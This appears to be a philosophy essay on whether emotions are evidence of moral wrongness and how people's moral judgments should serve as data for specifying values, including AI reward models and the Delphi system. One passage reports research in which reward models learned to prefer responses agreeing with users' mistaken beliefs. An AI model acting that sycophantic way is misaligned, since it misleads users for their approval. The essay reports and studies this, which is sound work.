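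This is a good account of how guilt might be evidence, but it doesn't show that James would have had no evidence without the guilt. Cowan defines sentimentalism as the view that emotions are *a* source of justification, and leaves open whether they are the only one. If James can get from the facts to a moral verdict through guilt, without a further moral premise, we need a reason why he couldn't do so through a calm intuition too. Cowan notes that one might wonder whether emotions are special on his proposal.

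### Emotions as shortcuts

Szigeti (2022), in *The heuristics theory of emotions and moderate rationalism*, argues that emotions are evidence about value but that we can also get evidence without them. He thinks emotions are heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, people judging how risky flying is tend to ask themselves how easily they can remember a plane crash. They overestimate the risk because crashes get a lot of news coverage. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether she has done wrong may ask whether she feels guilty, which is quick and often gives the right answer.

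On this theory, feelings and unemotional judgments pick out different properties, so fear picks out what is fearsome and calm judgment picks out what is dangerous. The two properties often go together, but a big hairy spider can be fearsome and harmless, while cigarettes are deadly but don't frighten people. One of Szigeti's examples of an unemotional judgment is that breaking a promise was wrong. He adds that such judgments can be instinctive or habitual as well as careful, so his theory allows for intuitions like Ben's.

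In the 2021 paper, Szigeti even uses colour-blindness to illustrate a weakness of feelings. Some colour-blind people reportedly see a murky grey where others see red or green, and he thinks resentment blurs moral distinctions in a similar way. On his view, we can't learn from studying when people feel resentment, however carefully, whether someone is blameworthy for an act he couldn't have avoided, or for adding imperceptibly to a harm that many people cause together.

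*No Need to Get Emotional?* has two cases of this kind. In the first, people who pollute a river along with thousands of others often feel little or no guilt, although philosophers who disagree about much else agree that they are often culpable. In the second, from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her two children will be killed, and if she refuses, both will be. After she chooses, she feels something like guilt, but philosophers disagree about whether it is guilt or regret. Unless we know which it is, we can hardly use it as evidence that she did wrong.

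Szigeti calls his position moderate rationalism. He thinks neither emotion nor unemotional judgment is the final authority on value. Emotion can correct judgment, as Huck's sympathy for Jim did. Szigeti thinks that when feeling and judgment agree, each makes the other more credible, and that when they disagree, each gives some reason to doubt the other. For example, if I judge that a situation is dangerous but feel no fear, I have some reason to think I am mistaken.

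If he is right, Ben's calm is some evidence against his intuition. Suppose half of the acts Ben hears about are wrong, and he gets indignant about 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the permissible ones. Going by his feelings alone, an act that leaves him calm has only a 20% chance of being wrong. But if years of organising lifts have dulled his feelings, so that he gets indignant about only 30% of the wrong acts and 5% of the permissible ones, the chance is about 42%. For Cleo, who is never indignant, it stays at 50%. The absence of a feeling is evidence only in someone who would probably have had the feeling if the act were wrong. Cleo may lack evidence that Ana has, but her calm doesn't count against her intuition.

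The theory works best for danger, because we can check for danger without relying on fear, for instance by counting how many people a spider has harmed. To find out how well guilt indicates wrongness, we would need to know which acts are wrong, and a sentimentalist denies that we can know this without relying on feeling at some point. Szigeti also says he mostly leaves aside how well sentimentalism works for very general properties such as moral wrongness, the property Ben's intuition is about.

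### The sentimentalist answer

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson deny that we can define danger without mentioning fear. As Szigeti reports their view, every such definition has counterexamples, and dangerous things have in common only that they merit fear. This would answer Szigeti's claim that fear and calm judgment pick out different properties. But a sentimentalist who accepts this account of danger must give up Kauppinen's second premise, that response-dependent properties appear only to people who are having the response. If danger is whatever merits fear, it is response-dependent, yet people often notice it calmly.

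Shoemaker instead accepts that resentment can be fitting whether or not a person could have acted otherwise, and concludes that blameworthiness is more varied than we thought. Szigeti objects that we could then learn very little from resentment about what the person did. He also asks how a sentimentalist can decide whether Sophie's guilt is fitting or whether her closeness to the situation has distorted it.

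Kauppinen's common point of view helps with some of these cases. A polluter can imagine living downstream, and he may then feel guilt that he didn't feel before, without first having to decide whether he is to blame. The common point of view helps less with Sophie, because someone can sympathise with her and with both children and still not know whether guilt is fitting.

Szigeti concedes that there may be no unemotional way to tell that something is funny. So the two sides can agree about jokes and disagree about whether wrongness is like being funny. One reason to think it isn't is that we revise moral verdicts when we learn facts, such as that an appointment was cancelled, and not just when an audience reacts differently. This reason isn't conclusive, because Kauppinen can say that learning such facts changes what a person would disapprove of from the common point of view.

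### Brady on attention and understanding

The philosopher Michael Brady, whose view Szigeti discusses, thinks emotions help us look for evidence but aren't evidence themselves. Suppose you hear a noise downstairs as you are falling asleep. Fear makes you listen for other noises and try to think of a harmless cause. What you find out may justify a belief about whether you are in danger, but the fear doesn't.

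Brady argues that treating fear as evidence means counting the same reasons twice. If a bull with sharp horns is charging at you, the horns and the charge are reasons both to be afraid and to judge that the bull is dangerous. If you then cite your fear as a further reason for that judgment, you are counting the horns and the charge again.

Szigeti replies that nothing is counted twice, because the fear is about whether the bull is fearsome and the judgment is about whether it is dangerous. But he accepts that both rest on the same horns and charge. Similarly, if a second doctor reads an X-ray and agrees with the first, the diagnosis becomes more credible, but there is still only one X-ray. Ana's indignation might likewise give her a second opinion about facts that Ben also knows. If so, Ben lacks only that second opinion, not all direct evidence that the act was wrong.

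According to Cowan, Brady also holds that the main goal of evaluative thinking is understanding, and that sentimentalists are wrong to focus on justification and knowledge. Someone who learns from a reliable friend that the man in bed acted wrongly may know this without understanding why. So perhaps an unfeeling person lacks understanding. But Ana could be indignant before she has any idea why, and Ben understands a good deal if it seems to him that the act is wrong because the neighbour was relying on the man.

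It is more plausible that Ben will fail to look for evidence. *No Need to Get Emotional?* cites research by Melissa Finucane and colleagues suggesting that people use feelings to mark information as meaningful, and find it hard to judge the importance of information that stirs no feeling in them. Similarly, the philosopher Peter Goldie described how he had known that ice was dangerous, but felt afraid and thought of the danger in a new way only after he slipped on it. Someone who feels nothing may need a substitute for feeling, such as a habit of asking who was relying on whom. Without one, Ben will probably miss evidence. But any evidence he does find can support his beliefs as well as it supports Ana's.

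### Does Ben borrow from his past indignation?

Ben used to be indignant about broken promises, so a sentimentalist can say that those earlier feelings support his calm intuition. Kauppinen mentions a similar idea from Linda Zagzebski, who holds that the most basic moral judgments are emotional states in which a person applies a "thick affective concept" to something. Such a concept both describes a thing and involves a feeling about it, as "contemptible" perhaps does. Judgments that use thin concepts, such as "wrong", come at a further level. Kauppinen compares what happened to him after he read the footbridge case 468 times to what Zagzebski calls the "thinning" of moral judgment. On this picture, Ben once found breaking promises contemptible and was indignant about it, and now he just judges that it is wrong.

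This may well be how Ben came to have his intuition, but its origin doesn't settle what supports it now. A child who learns to add on her fingers may later see that seven and five make twelve without relying on them. Ben can also do more than remember his old verdicts, since he can judge a broken promise of a kind he has never come across. By contrast, a woman who goes blind at forty can remember that postboxes are red, but she can't tell the colour of a car she has never seen.

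We can test whether the intuition's support comes only from past feelings by supposing that those feelings were unreliable. Imagine Ben realises that he used to be indignant with drivers mainly because he envied their cars. If nothing about the man in bed strikes him as making the act wrong, and the word "wrong" just comes to mind, he has lost his reason to trust it, because its support came from those feelings. But if the neighbour's reliance on the man still strikes him as what makes the act wrong, the discovery gives him a reason to reconsider his belief, though not necessarily to give it up.

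On the seemings account, if the act seems wrong to Ben now, his past matters only if it gives him a reason for doubt. If the act no longer seems wrong and he is merely inclined to think it is, the most he can rely on is memory. Kauppinen, however, thinks that an "intuitive attraction" derived from a sentiment can justify a belief to some degree, though less than an intuition does. But the principle he relies on is about how things *appear*, and he says that attractions lack the presentational aspect of appearances. Presumably he counts them because the sentiment behind them could still produce a real appearance. In that case, attractions provide support only indirectly, and he needs more than the principle to explain how.

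On the reliability account, Ben's past matters only so far as it trained him to judge accurately. Feelings have to meet the same standard. Carter points out in *Epistemic Perceptualism, Skill and the Regress Problem* that emotions wouldn't give even prima facie justification if they were no better than guesses, however much they resembled perception in other ways. So the mere fact that Ben once felt indignation can't make his intuition reliable.

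### What would Cleo's intuition rest on?

Cleo has no moral feelings of her own, but she could rely on other people's. The sentimentalists whom Szigeti criticises allow this. Someone can be justified in believing that a mailbox is red because a friend says so, as long as somebody has seen it. Likewise, they would say, Cleo can be justified in believing that an act is wrong as long as somebody was once indignant about acts like it. She would then be like the anthropologist who has never felt awe. Mark Johnston, whom Szigeti quotes, goes further and says that someone who has never been moved by beauty, charm or horror is ignorant of these values. But most of his examples concern taste and attraction, and they don't include broken promises.

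Cleo may also have evidence of her own. She has been cold, in pain and disappointed, so she knows what it is like to be left waiting, even if she feels nothing when she thinks about the neighbour. This helps her know that being stranded was *bad for* the neighbour. To conclude that it was *wrong* to strand the neighbour, she also needs an intuition, an argument with a moral premise, or someone's word. If it seems wrong to her, then on the seemings account she has some justification, even though neither she nor anyone she learnt from was ever indignant. To deny this, a sentimentalist has to show that nothing can seem wrong to her, so the dispute again depends on Kauppinen's second premise.

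For a reliabilist, it matters more which of the two ways she actually learnt to judge. If she learnt by noticing what broken promises do to people, she may be like a colour-blind man with a meter that measures wavelengths of light. He can't see red, but he has excellent evidence about which things are red, and in a dim room he may identify them better than his friends do. If she learnt from the tutor, she also judges whistling and brown shoes to be wrong, so her intuitions are less reliable.

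A sentimentalist will point out that someone had to calibrate the meter to what people see as red, and will say that people with feelings must also calibrate Cleo's responses. That is true if feelings determine what is wrong. If they don't, Cleo can compare her intuitions with one another and with other people's, as Ana must.

The comparison with colour-blindness works much better for a being that has never liked, disliked or wanted anything. Such a being could know that stranded people shiver and phone for taxis, but it is hard to see how it could find out that being stranded is bad for them unless someone told it.

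## How should people's evaluative judgments be used as data for specifying values?

A being that had never wanted anything would have to learn from others that it is bad to be stranded. People who write a hospital's rules, or decide what an AI system should aim at, have wants and feelings of their own, but they still rely a good deal on asking others which acts are wrong or which outcomes are better. They use the answers to specify values, that is, to decide what a rule or a machine should protect or promote. To treat these answers as data, they need to know what the answers are evidence of.

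### Ross's data and Rawls's filter

Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics" and compared them to the perceptions that a natural science builds on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he considered at least some of these convictions to be knowledge, which philosophers neither prove nor disprove. He therefore complained that utilitarians oversimplify morality when they deny that a promise matters in itself.

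Ross didn't think all the data were good. Some convictions are unclear or contradict each other, and philosophers may have to discard some as illusions. But he thought a conviction should give way only to other convictions that survive reflection better, and never just because a theory demands it. He even suggested that some of our strongest feelings of repulsion might be relics of forgotten taboos, so on his view a strong feeling doesn't protect a conviction from revision.

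Bedke notes that philosophers who think of intuitions as seemings treat the seemings, rather than convictions, as data. This matters when collecting people's answers, because people also have convictions that never struck them as true.

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that moral philosophers use "considered judgments" as their starting data. People make these judgments in conditions that favour getting the answer right. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) lists four such conditions: the person wants to reach the correct judgment, is calm and clear-headed, doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer, and is confident of it or sticks to it over time. In a passage that T. R. Edward quotes, Rawls says that we can leave aside judgments "given when we are upset or frightened".

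This filter allows emotional judgments. Ana can be indignant about the man in bed and still be clear-headed, and Hume's calm passions would pass too. People may also reach a considered judgment by inference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out, so it needn't be an intuition.

Considered judgments are only the starting point of Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium. Suppose Ana judges that the man in bed acted wrongly, and explains this by the principle that it is always wrong to break a promise. She then thinks of a driver who breaks the same promise to take an injured child to hospital, and judges that he acted rightly. She can give up the judgment about the driver or change the principle. Here she will probably change the principle, but in another case she might give up the judgment. She goes back and forth until her judgments and principles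 agree. In the "wide" version of the method, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and evidence from psychology and other sciences about where her judgments come from. She may revise any judgment, including the ones she started with.

### Do the two accounts of justification support the filter?

According to phenomenal conservatism, a claim that seems true to an upset person has some support unless she has a defeater. A reason to think that being upset distorts her judgment would be a defeater, but being upset isn't one by itself. If Ana is furious because someone has just stolen her car, she has such a reason when she judges the man in bed. If she is upset from thinking about the neighbour waiting in her coat, it isn't clear that she does. So this account supports discounting some judgments made while upset, after looking into what caused the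 upset, but not discarding them all in advance.

A reliabilist would support the filter if people judged correctly more often when calm than when upset. Rawls didn't claim to have shown this, and the experiments on emotion and moral judgment don't show that it is generally true either. Rechnitzer and Schmidt call his filter "weak" because it is meant to remove judgments with an obvious source of error but gives the remaining ones no credibility of their own.

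Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath think the filter lets in too many judgments. Someone could judge, calmly and confidently and with nothing to gain, that "one is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". They conclude that the method should start only from judgments that already have something in their favour, and that the important question is then what counts in their favour.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that such a judgment would almost certainly not survive a wide reflective equilibrium. It conflicts with nearly everything else people believe about killing, and it is hard to think of any argument for it with plausible premises. This is a good reply about one bizarre judgment, but it is less reassuring about Dr Gustoff, the lecturer who finds it obvious that the poor deserve contempt. If he had grown up among people who agreed with him, his judgments about charity, wages and manners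 might all fit with his contempt and seem to confirm it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept that the method doesn't guarantee truth, and that a judgment that did survive would be reasonable for that person to hold. But showing that a judgment is reasonable for Gustoff to hold isn't enough for someone collecting his answers as evidence of what is right.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt also argue that Rawls's filter excludes too much. Strong emotion can make people aware of an injustice that they don't yet have the words to describe. The confidence condition is just as troublesome. They quote Sem de Maagt's example of a person who hesitantly judged that homosexuality wasn't a sin at a time when most people thought it was. The filter would have discarded that judgment because it was hesitant.

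They recommend including all these judgments and considering anger, self-interest and doubt when deciding which ones to revise. They allow that a filter may save time when an inquiry has to finish quickly. Their proposal fits both accounts of justification better than Rawls's does, since on both accounts a feeling matters only if there is reason to think it misleads. But it works only if whoever weighs the judgments knows about the anger or the doubt. Ana usually knows when she is angry, but a person with a thousand survey answers doesn't know which of them came from angry people unless the survey asked.

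### Having an intuition and collecting reports of one

Suppose Dora runs such a survey, and Ben ticks "wrong" for the man in bed. If the act seems wrong to Ben, then according to phenomenal conservatism he has some justification for believing that it was wrong. The principle doesn't justify Dora in the same way, because she has no intuition about the act, only Ben's answer. His tick justifies her in believing that he gave this answer. To conclude that the act was wrong, she must also suppose that Ben's answers tend to be true, or take his word for it.

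Ralph Wedgwood thinks the difference between one's own moral intuitions and other people's is important. In his view, people may base moral beliefs directly on their own current intuitions without first checking whether they are reliable, but nobody can do this with someone else's intuition. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* defends the opposite view, which it calls Parity of Trust. On this view, knowing that another person has a moral intuition gives me as much prima facie justification as having it myself, all else being equal.

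The argument for parity begins with a person considering the Loop Case, a version of the trolley problem in which the side track leads back to the five people and the trolley stops only because it hits the one. Turning the trolley seems permissible to him. After a break, he rereads the case just as carefully, and now turning it seems impermissible. If present intuitions had a special authority that remembered ones lacked, he could side with the second. Most people will agree that he should suspend judgment instead, so an intuition he remembers apparently counts as much as the one he is having. The paper then uses Derek Parfit's imagined case of a brain divided between two bodies to argue that it can't make a fundamental difference whether the other intuition was one's own or someone else's.

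The smoker's case is persuasive, but extending it to other people is more doubtful, because he knows far more about how he was thinking ten minutes ago than about how a stranger thinks. Even if the extension is sound, it helps Dora only a little. Parity of Trust applies only when she knows that Ben has the intuition, and a tick may instead come from a guess or from something he learnt at school. The principle also gives her no way to settle a dispute. If she initially trusts everyone equally, and 600 people report one intuition while 400 report the contrary, she still has to find out whether the 600 reached their view independently or took it from the same source.

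Dora could treat the answers as testimony. Some philosophers think that a person's word is a reason to believe what he says even if we have no evidence that he is reliable. Alison Hills argues that other people's word generally counts for less on moral questions than on other questions. Also, if Dora learns only *that* the man in bed acted wrongly, she doesn't know what her rule should say about a driver whose car breaks down on the way. She needs to know what about the story made the act seem wrong.

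Several researchers have tried to bring other people's judgments into reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions that draw on survey data. It also describes a study of social disadvantage for which Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised their theory in response. Alice Baderin would use the public's verdicts about particular cases but not its theories, because those verdicts don't depend on the principles the philosopher is trying to test. This is an advantage over philosophers' own verdicts, but the adjustment goes only one way. Dora can change her principle to fit Ben's answer, but she can't change his answer to fit a good principle without going back to ask whether he has changed his mind, which surveys rarely do.

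### Recording what people value

Dora may reply that this is irrelevant because she wants to record what people value, not find out what is valuable. Rawls said that reflective equilibrium could be seen as "a kind of psychology", which doesn't presuppose any objective moral truths.

An answer is then accurate if the person values what she says she values, so the standard of reliability changes. Dora could check whether people give the same answer next month, whether their answer fits what they do, and whether they stand by it once they know more. Gustoff's answers would probably do very well on all these tests.

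What feelings are evidence of also depends on what Dora wants to know. Ana's anger is part of the answer if Dora is asking how much Ana cares about promises, but if she is asking whether the act was wrong, the anger matters only if it affects how likely Ana is to be right. Ben's calm is harder to interpret. He may care a great deal and no longer get upset, or he may have ticked "wrong" just because the word came to mind, in which case the tick is weak evidence of what he cares about now.

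Disagreement also has to be treated differently. If 60 people in a building value quiet evenings and 40 value music, the 40 haven't made a mistake that the majority can correct. Dora has to find a fair compromise, and she can't work out what is fair by counting the answers.

She also needs a reason to act on what people value. If she leaves out Gustoff's contempt for the poor, she must think it is mistaken or unfair to the people he despises, so she is asking what is valuable and not just what people value. If she includes it, she has decided that everyone's values should count, whatever they are, which is a substantive moral claim that her survey can't justify. The reply gives her a clear empirical task, but she still has to answer the moral question.

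### One hundred and one judges

Suppose again that Dora wants the truth, and that her yes-or-no question has a right answer. She asks 101 people. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

P = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), for *k* from 51 to 101.

This comes to about 98%. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved more generally that if each judge is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. This result seems a very good reason to collect as many judgments as possible, even rather poor ones.

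Now suppose that on a fifth of the questions, a shared bias makes each judge right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right about 2% of the time on those questions and about 79% of the time overall (0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 2%). With 1,001 judges the overall figure would rise to 80%, and adding more judges would not raise it further. On the biased questions, a larger sample would only make Dora more confident of the wrong answer.

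Would it help to count only the calm judges? Suppose 31 of the 101 are calm. A bias might affect only the 70 who are upset, or it might affect everyone, as a shared upbringing could.

| How often the majority is right | Counting all 101 | Counting only the 31 calm judges |
|---|---|---|
| The bias affects only the upset judges | about 83% | about 87% |
| The bias affects everyone | about 79% | about 72% |

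In the first row, the filter removes the judges whom the bias misleads, and this helps slightly more than losing 70 votes hurts. In the second row, the calm judges are just as biased as the others, so the filter only makes the sample smaller. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the comparison shows that Dora can't decide whether to filter until she knows where the bias comes from.

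Dora would do better to keep all the answers and record which judges were calm. If the bias affects only upset people, then on the biased questions about 60% of the calm judges will give one answer and about 60% of the upset judges will give the other. The two groups will agree on the remaining questions. Dora can use the split to find the questions she should look at more closely, but not to decide which group is right, because the upset judges may have noticed something that the calm ones missed. If the bias affects everyone, there will be no split, and she will need another way to detect it.

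### How choices become a reward

Developers of AI systems collect judgments on a far larger scale. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two responses to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. After many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

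P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty if it drifts too far from how it wrote before. Some newer methods adjust the language model on the choices directly, without a separate reward model, but they learn from the same sort of data.

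If 60% of people prefer A, the formula makes A's score higher by about 0.41. But that 60% could come about in very different ways. Perhaps A clearly seemed better to 60 of 100 people and B to the other 40. Or perhaps 20 people saw that A was better, and the other 80 couldn't tell and picked at random, with half choosing A. The reward model learns the same difference in score from both cases, although there is serious disagreement in the first and none in the second. The difference is also the same whether the people who chose A were indignant about B, had thought about it for ten minutes, or were rushing to finish.

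Developers can record more than this. When Meta trained its Llama 2 models in 2023, it also asked people how much better the chosen response was, with options down to "negligibly better" or unsure. These ratings would help separate the two cases, although they record how large the difference seemed and not why it seemed that large.

Shared biases affect the reward as easily as they affect Dora's majority. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistaken belief to a correct one. The questions were factual, so the researchers knew the right answers. They would have found the bias much harder to detect if the questions had been moral.

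### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes a more direct attempt to teach a machine people's moral judgments. The researchers trained a language model called Delphi on their Commonsense Norm Bank, a dataset of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Given a short description of an act, Delphi would output a verdict. For instance, it classified helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as not good.

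The researchers built the Norm Bank by combining existing datasets on social norms, commonsense morality, short moral stories and social prejudice, rather than collecting new judgments. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, had already labelled the examples, and the researchers kept those labels unchanged. When people checked Delphi's answers to new questions, they accepted more than nine in ten of them.

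Delphi's predictions are impressive because short descriptions of acts can differ in many ways, and it had to handle combinations it had never seen. But the test measured agreement with people. A system that perfectly predicted what the majority of Dora's 101 judges would say would get full marks on a test of this kind, yet 21% of its answers would be false. The researchers called the judgments "descriptive", and Delphi's answers may describe very well what such crowdworkers would say. Treating those answers as moral advice requires assuming that the crowdworkers are usually right, and the test gives no evidence for that.

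Like the ticks in Dora's survey, the labels also don't show which of the judgments came from intuitions, let alone from unemotional ones.

### Do language models copy or amplify people's biases?

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several large language models and 285 people from a representative US sample. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set better consequences against a moral rule, the models had a stronger tendency than the people to favour doing nothing.

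A deontologist might object that refusing to harm one person in order to help others is not a bias. The second study, with 474 participants, avoids this objection. Most of the models tended to answer "no" both when the researchers asked whether to act and when they asked whether to refrain from acting. At least one of those answers must be wrong whatever the moral truth is, and the same holds when people's verdicts on a trolley case change with its description. The human participants shared the models' preference for inaction but not their bias toward answering "no".

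A third study, with 491 participants, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. In the fourth, the researchers compared models with and without the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. If so, training that is supposed to make a model respond as people want can strengthen a human bias and add a new one, and copying what people wrote is only part of the problem.

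Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the biases in the systems people use in 2026 may be quite different in size. Researchers can still apply the method to any new model, because the yes-or-no comparison requires no agreement about ethics. The models' mistakes can be explained without supposing that the models felt anything, which is another reason not to treat calm as a sign of accuracy.

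### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences as the goal, not just to how developers collect them. They argue that preferences leave out most of the content of people's values. Someone might prefer one response because it is honest and another because it is kind, but a record of her choices wouldn't include either reason. They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. A single score would then be more precise than the person's values are. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

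These are philosophical arguments, so they don't show that systems built this way would behave better. The first objection is convincing because a choice without its reason is a poor guide to cases that nobody has judged, which is why Dora couldn't extend Ben's answer to a driver whose car breaks down. But the proposal still needs moral judgments as data. People who negotiate a standard for assistants will rely on what seems right to them, and a bias they all share will pass into the standard as easily as into a reward model. The advantage of a written standard is that people can read and dispute it, which they can't do with a score.

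### What to record and how to weight it

If Dora knew how reliable each judge was, their mistakes were independent, and she had no prior reason to favour either answer, she could use probability theory to find the best way to combine their yes-or-no answers. Each judge would get the weight ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's chance of being right. A judge who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, so the better judge outweighs three of the weaker ones. A judge who only guesses gets zero. One who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so her "yes" counts as weak evidence for "no".

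Someone who rejects reliabilism can also use these weights. Sinhababu cites Earl Conee, an internalist who accepts that a person who knows most beliefs of a certain class are true has an ordinary inductive reason to believe the others. Dora needs such reasons anyway, because she doesn't share her judges' seemings.

It is hard to estimate *p*, the probability that a judge's verdict is true. Giving more weight to judges who usually agree with the majority is reasonable when mistakes are independent, but on questions with a shared bias it gives more weight to the judges who have the bias. It is safer to ask each judge about the same case in two equivalent wordings. If her verdict changes on 30% of the pairs, one of her two answers in each of those pairs is wrong, so at most 85% of all her answers are true. Like disagreement between people, this gives only an upper limit on *p*.

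Dora should also record some things about each judgment besides the verdict. The reasons for recording them are not equally well supported.

| What to record | How it would help | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording and the order of the questions | A verdict that changes with either isn't a stable response to the act | Tested: both change people's answers |
| Whether the claim seemed true, or the person guessed or repeated what she had learnt | Guesses can get less weight | Inferred, and people may report this badly |
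| Any feeling, and what it was about | Anger about something else can be discounted | Partly tested: unrelated disgust has almost no effect, but other emotions need more study |
| Which detail struck the person as the reason | Dora can change that detail and ask again | Tested that changing details changes verdicts; inferred that the reasons people give predict how |
| Where the person learnt the view | Answers with one source can count as fewer than they are | The arithmetic is certain, but nobody knows how much dependence there is |

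Researchers could test whether records like these would improve the values that people specify by giving the same survey to two groups. One group would give only verdicts, and the other would also say what struck them as the reason, how sure they were and what they felt. The researchers would fit one model to each group's answers and compare how well the models predict people's verdicts on new cases after they have had time to reflect. They would also have to ask some people for reasons and then discard the reasons, since being asked may change the verdict. The result would show only which records best predict what people think on reflection, so researchers would still need the tests for inconsistency to address any bias that survives reflection.
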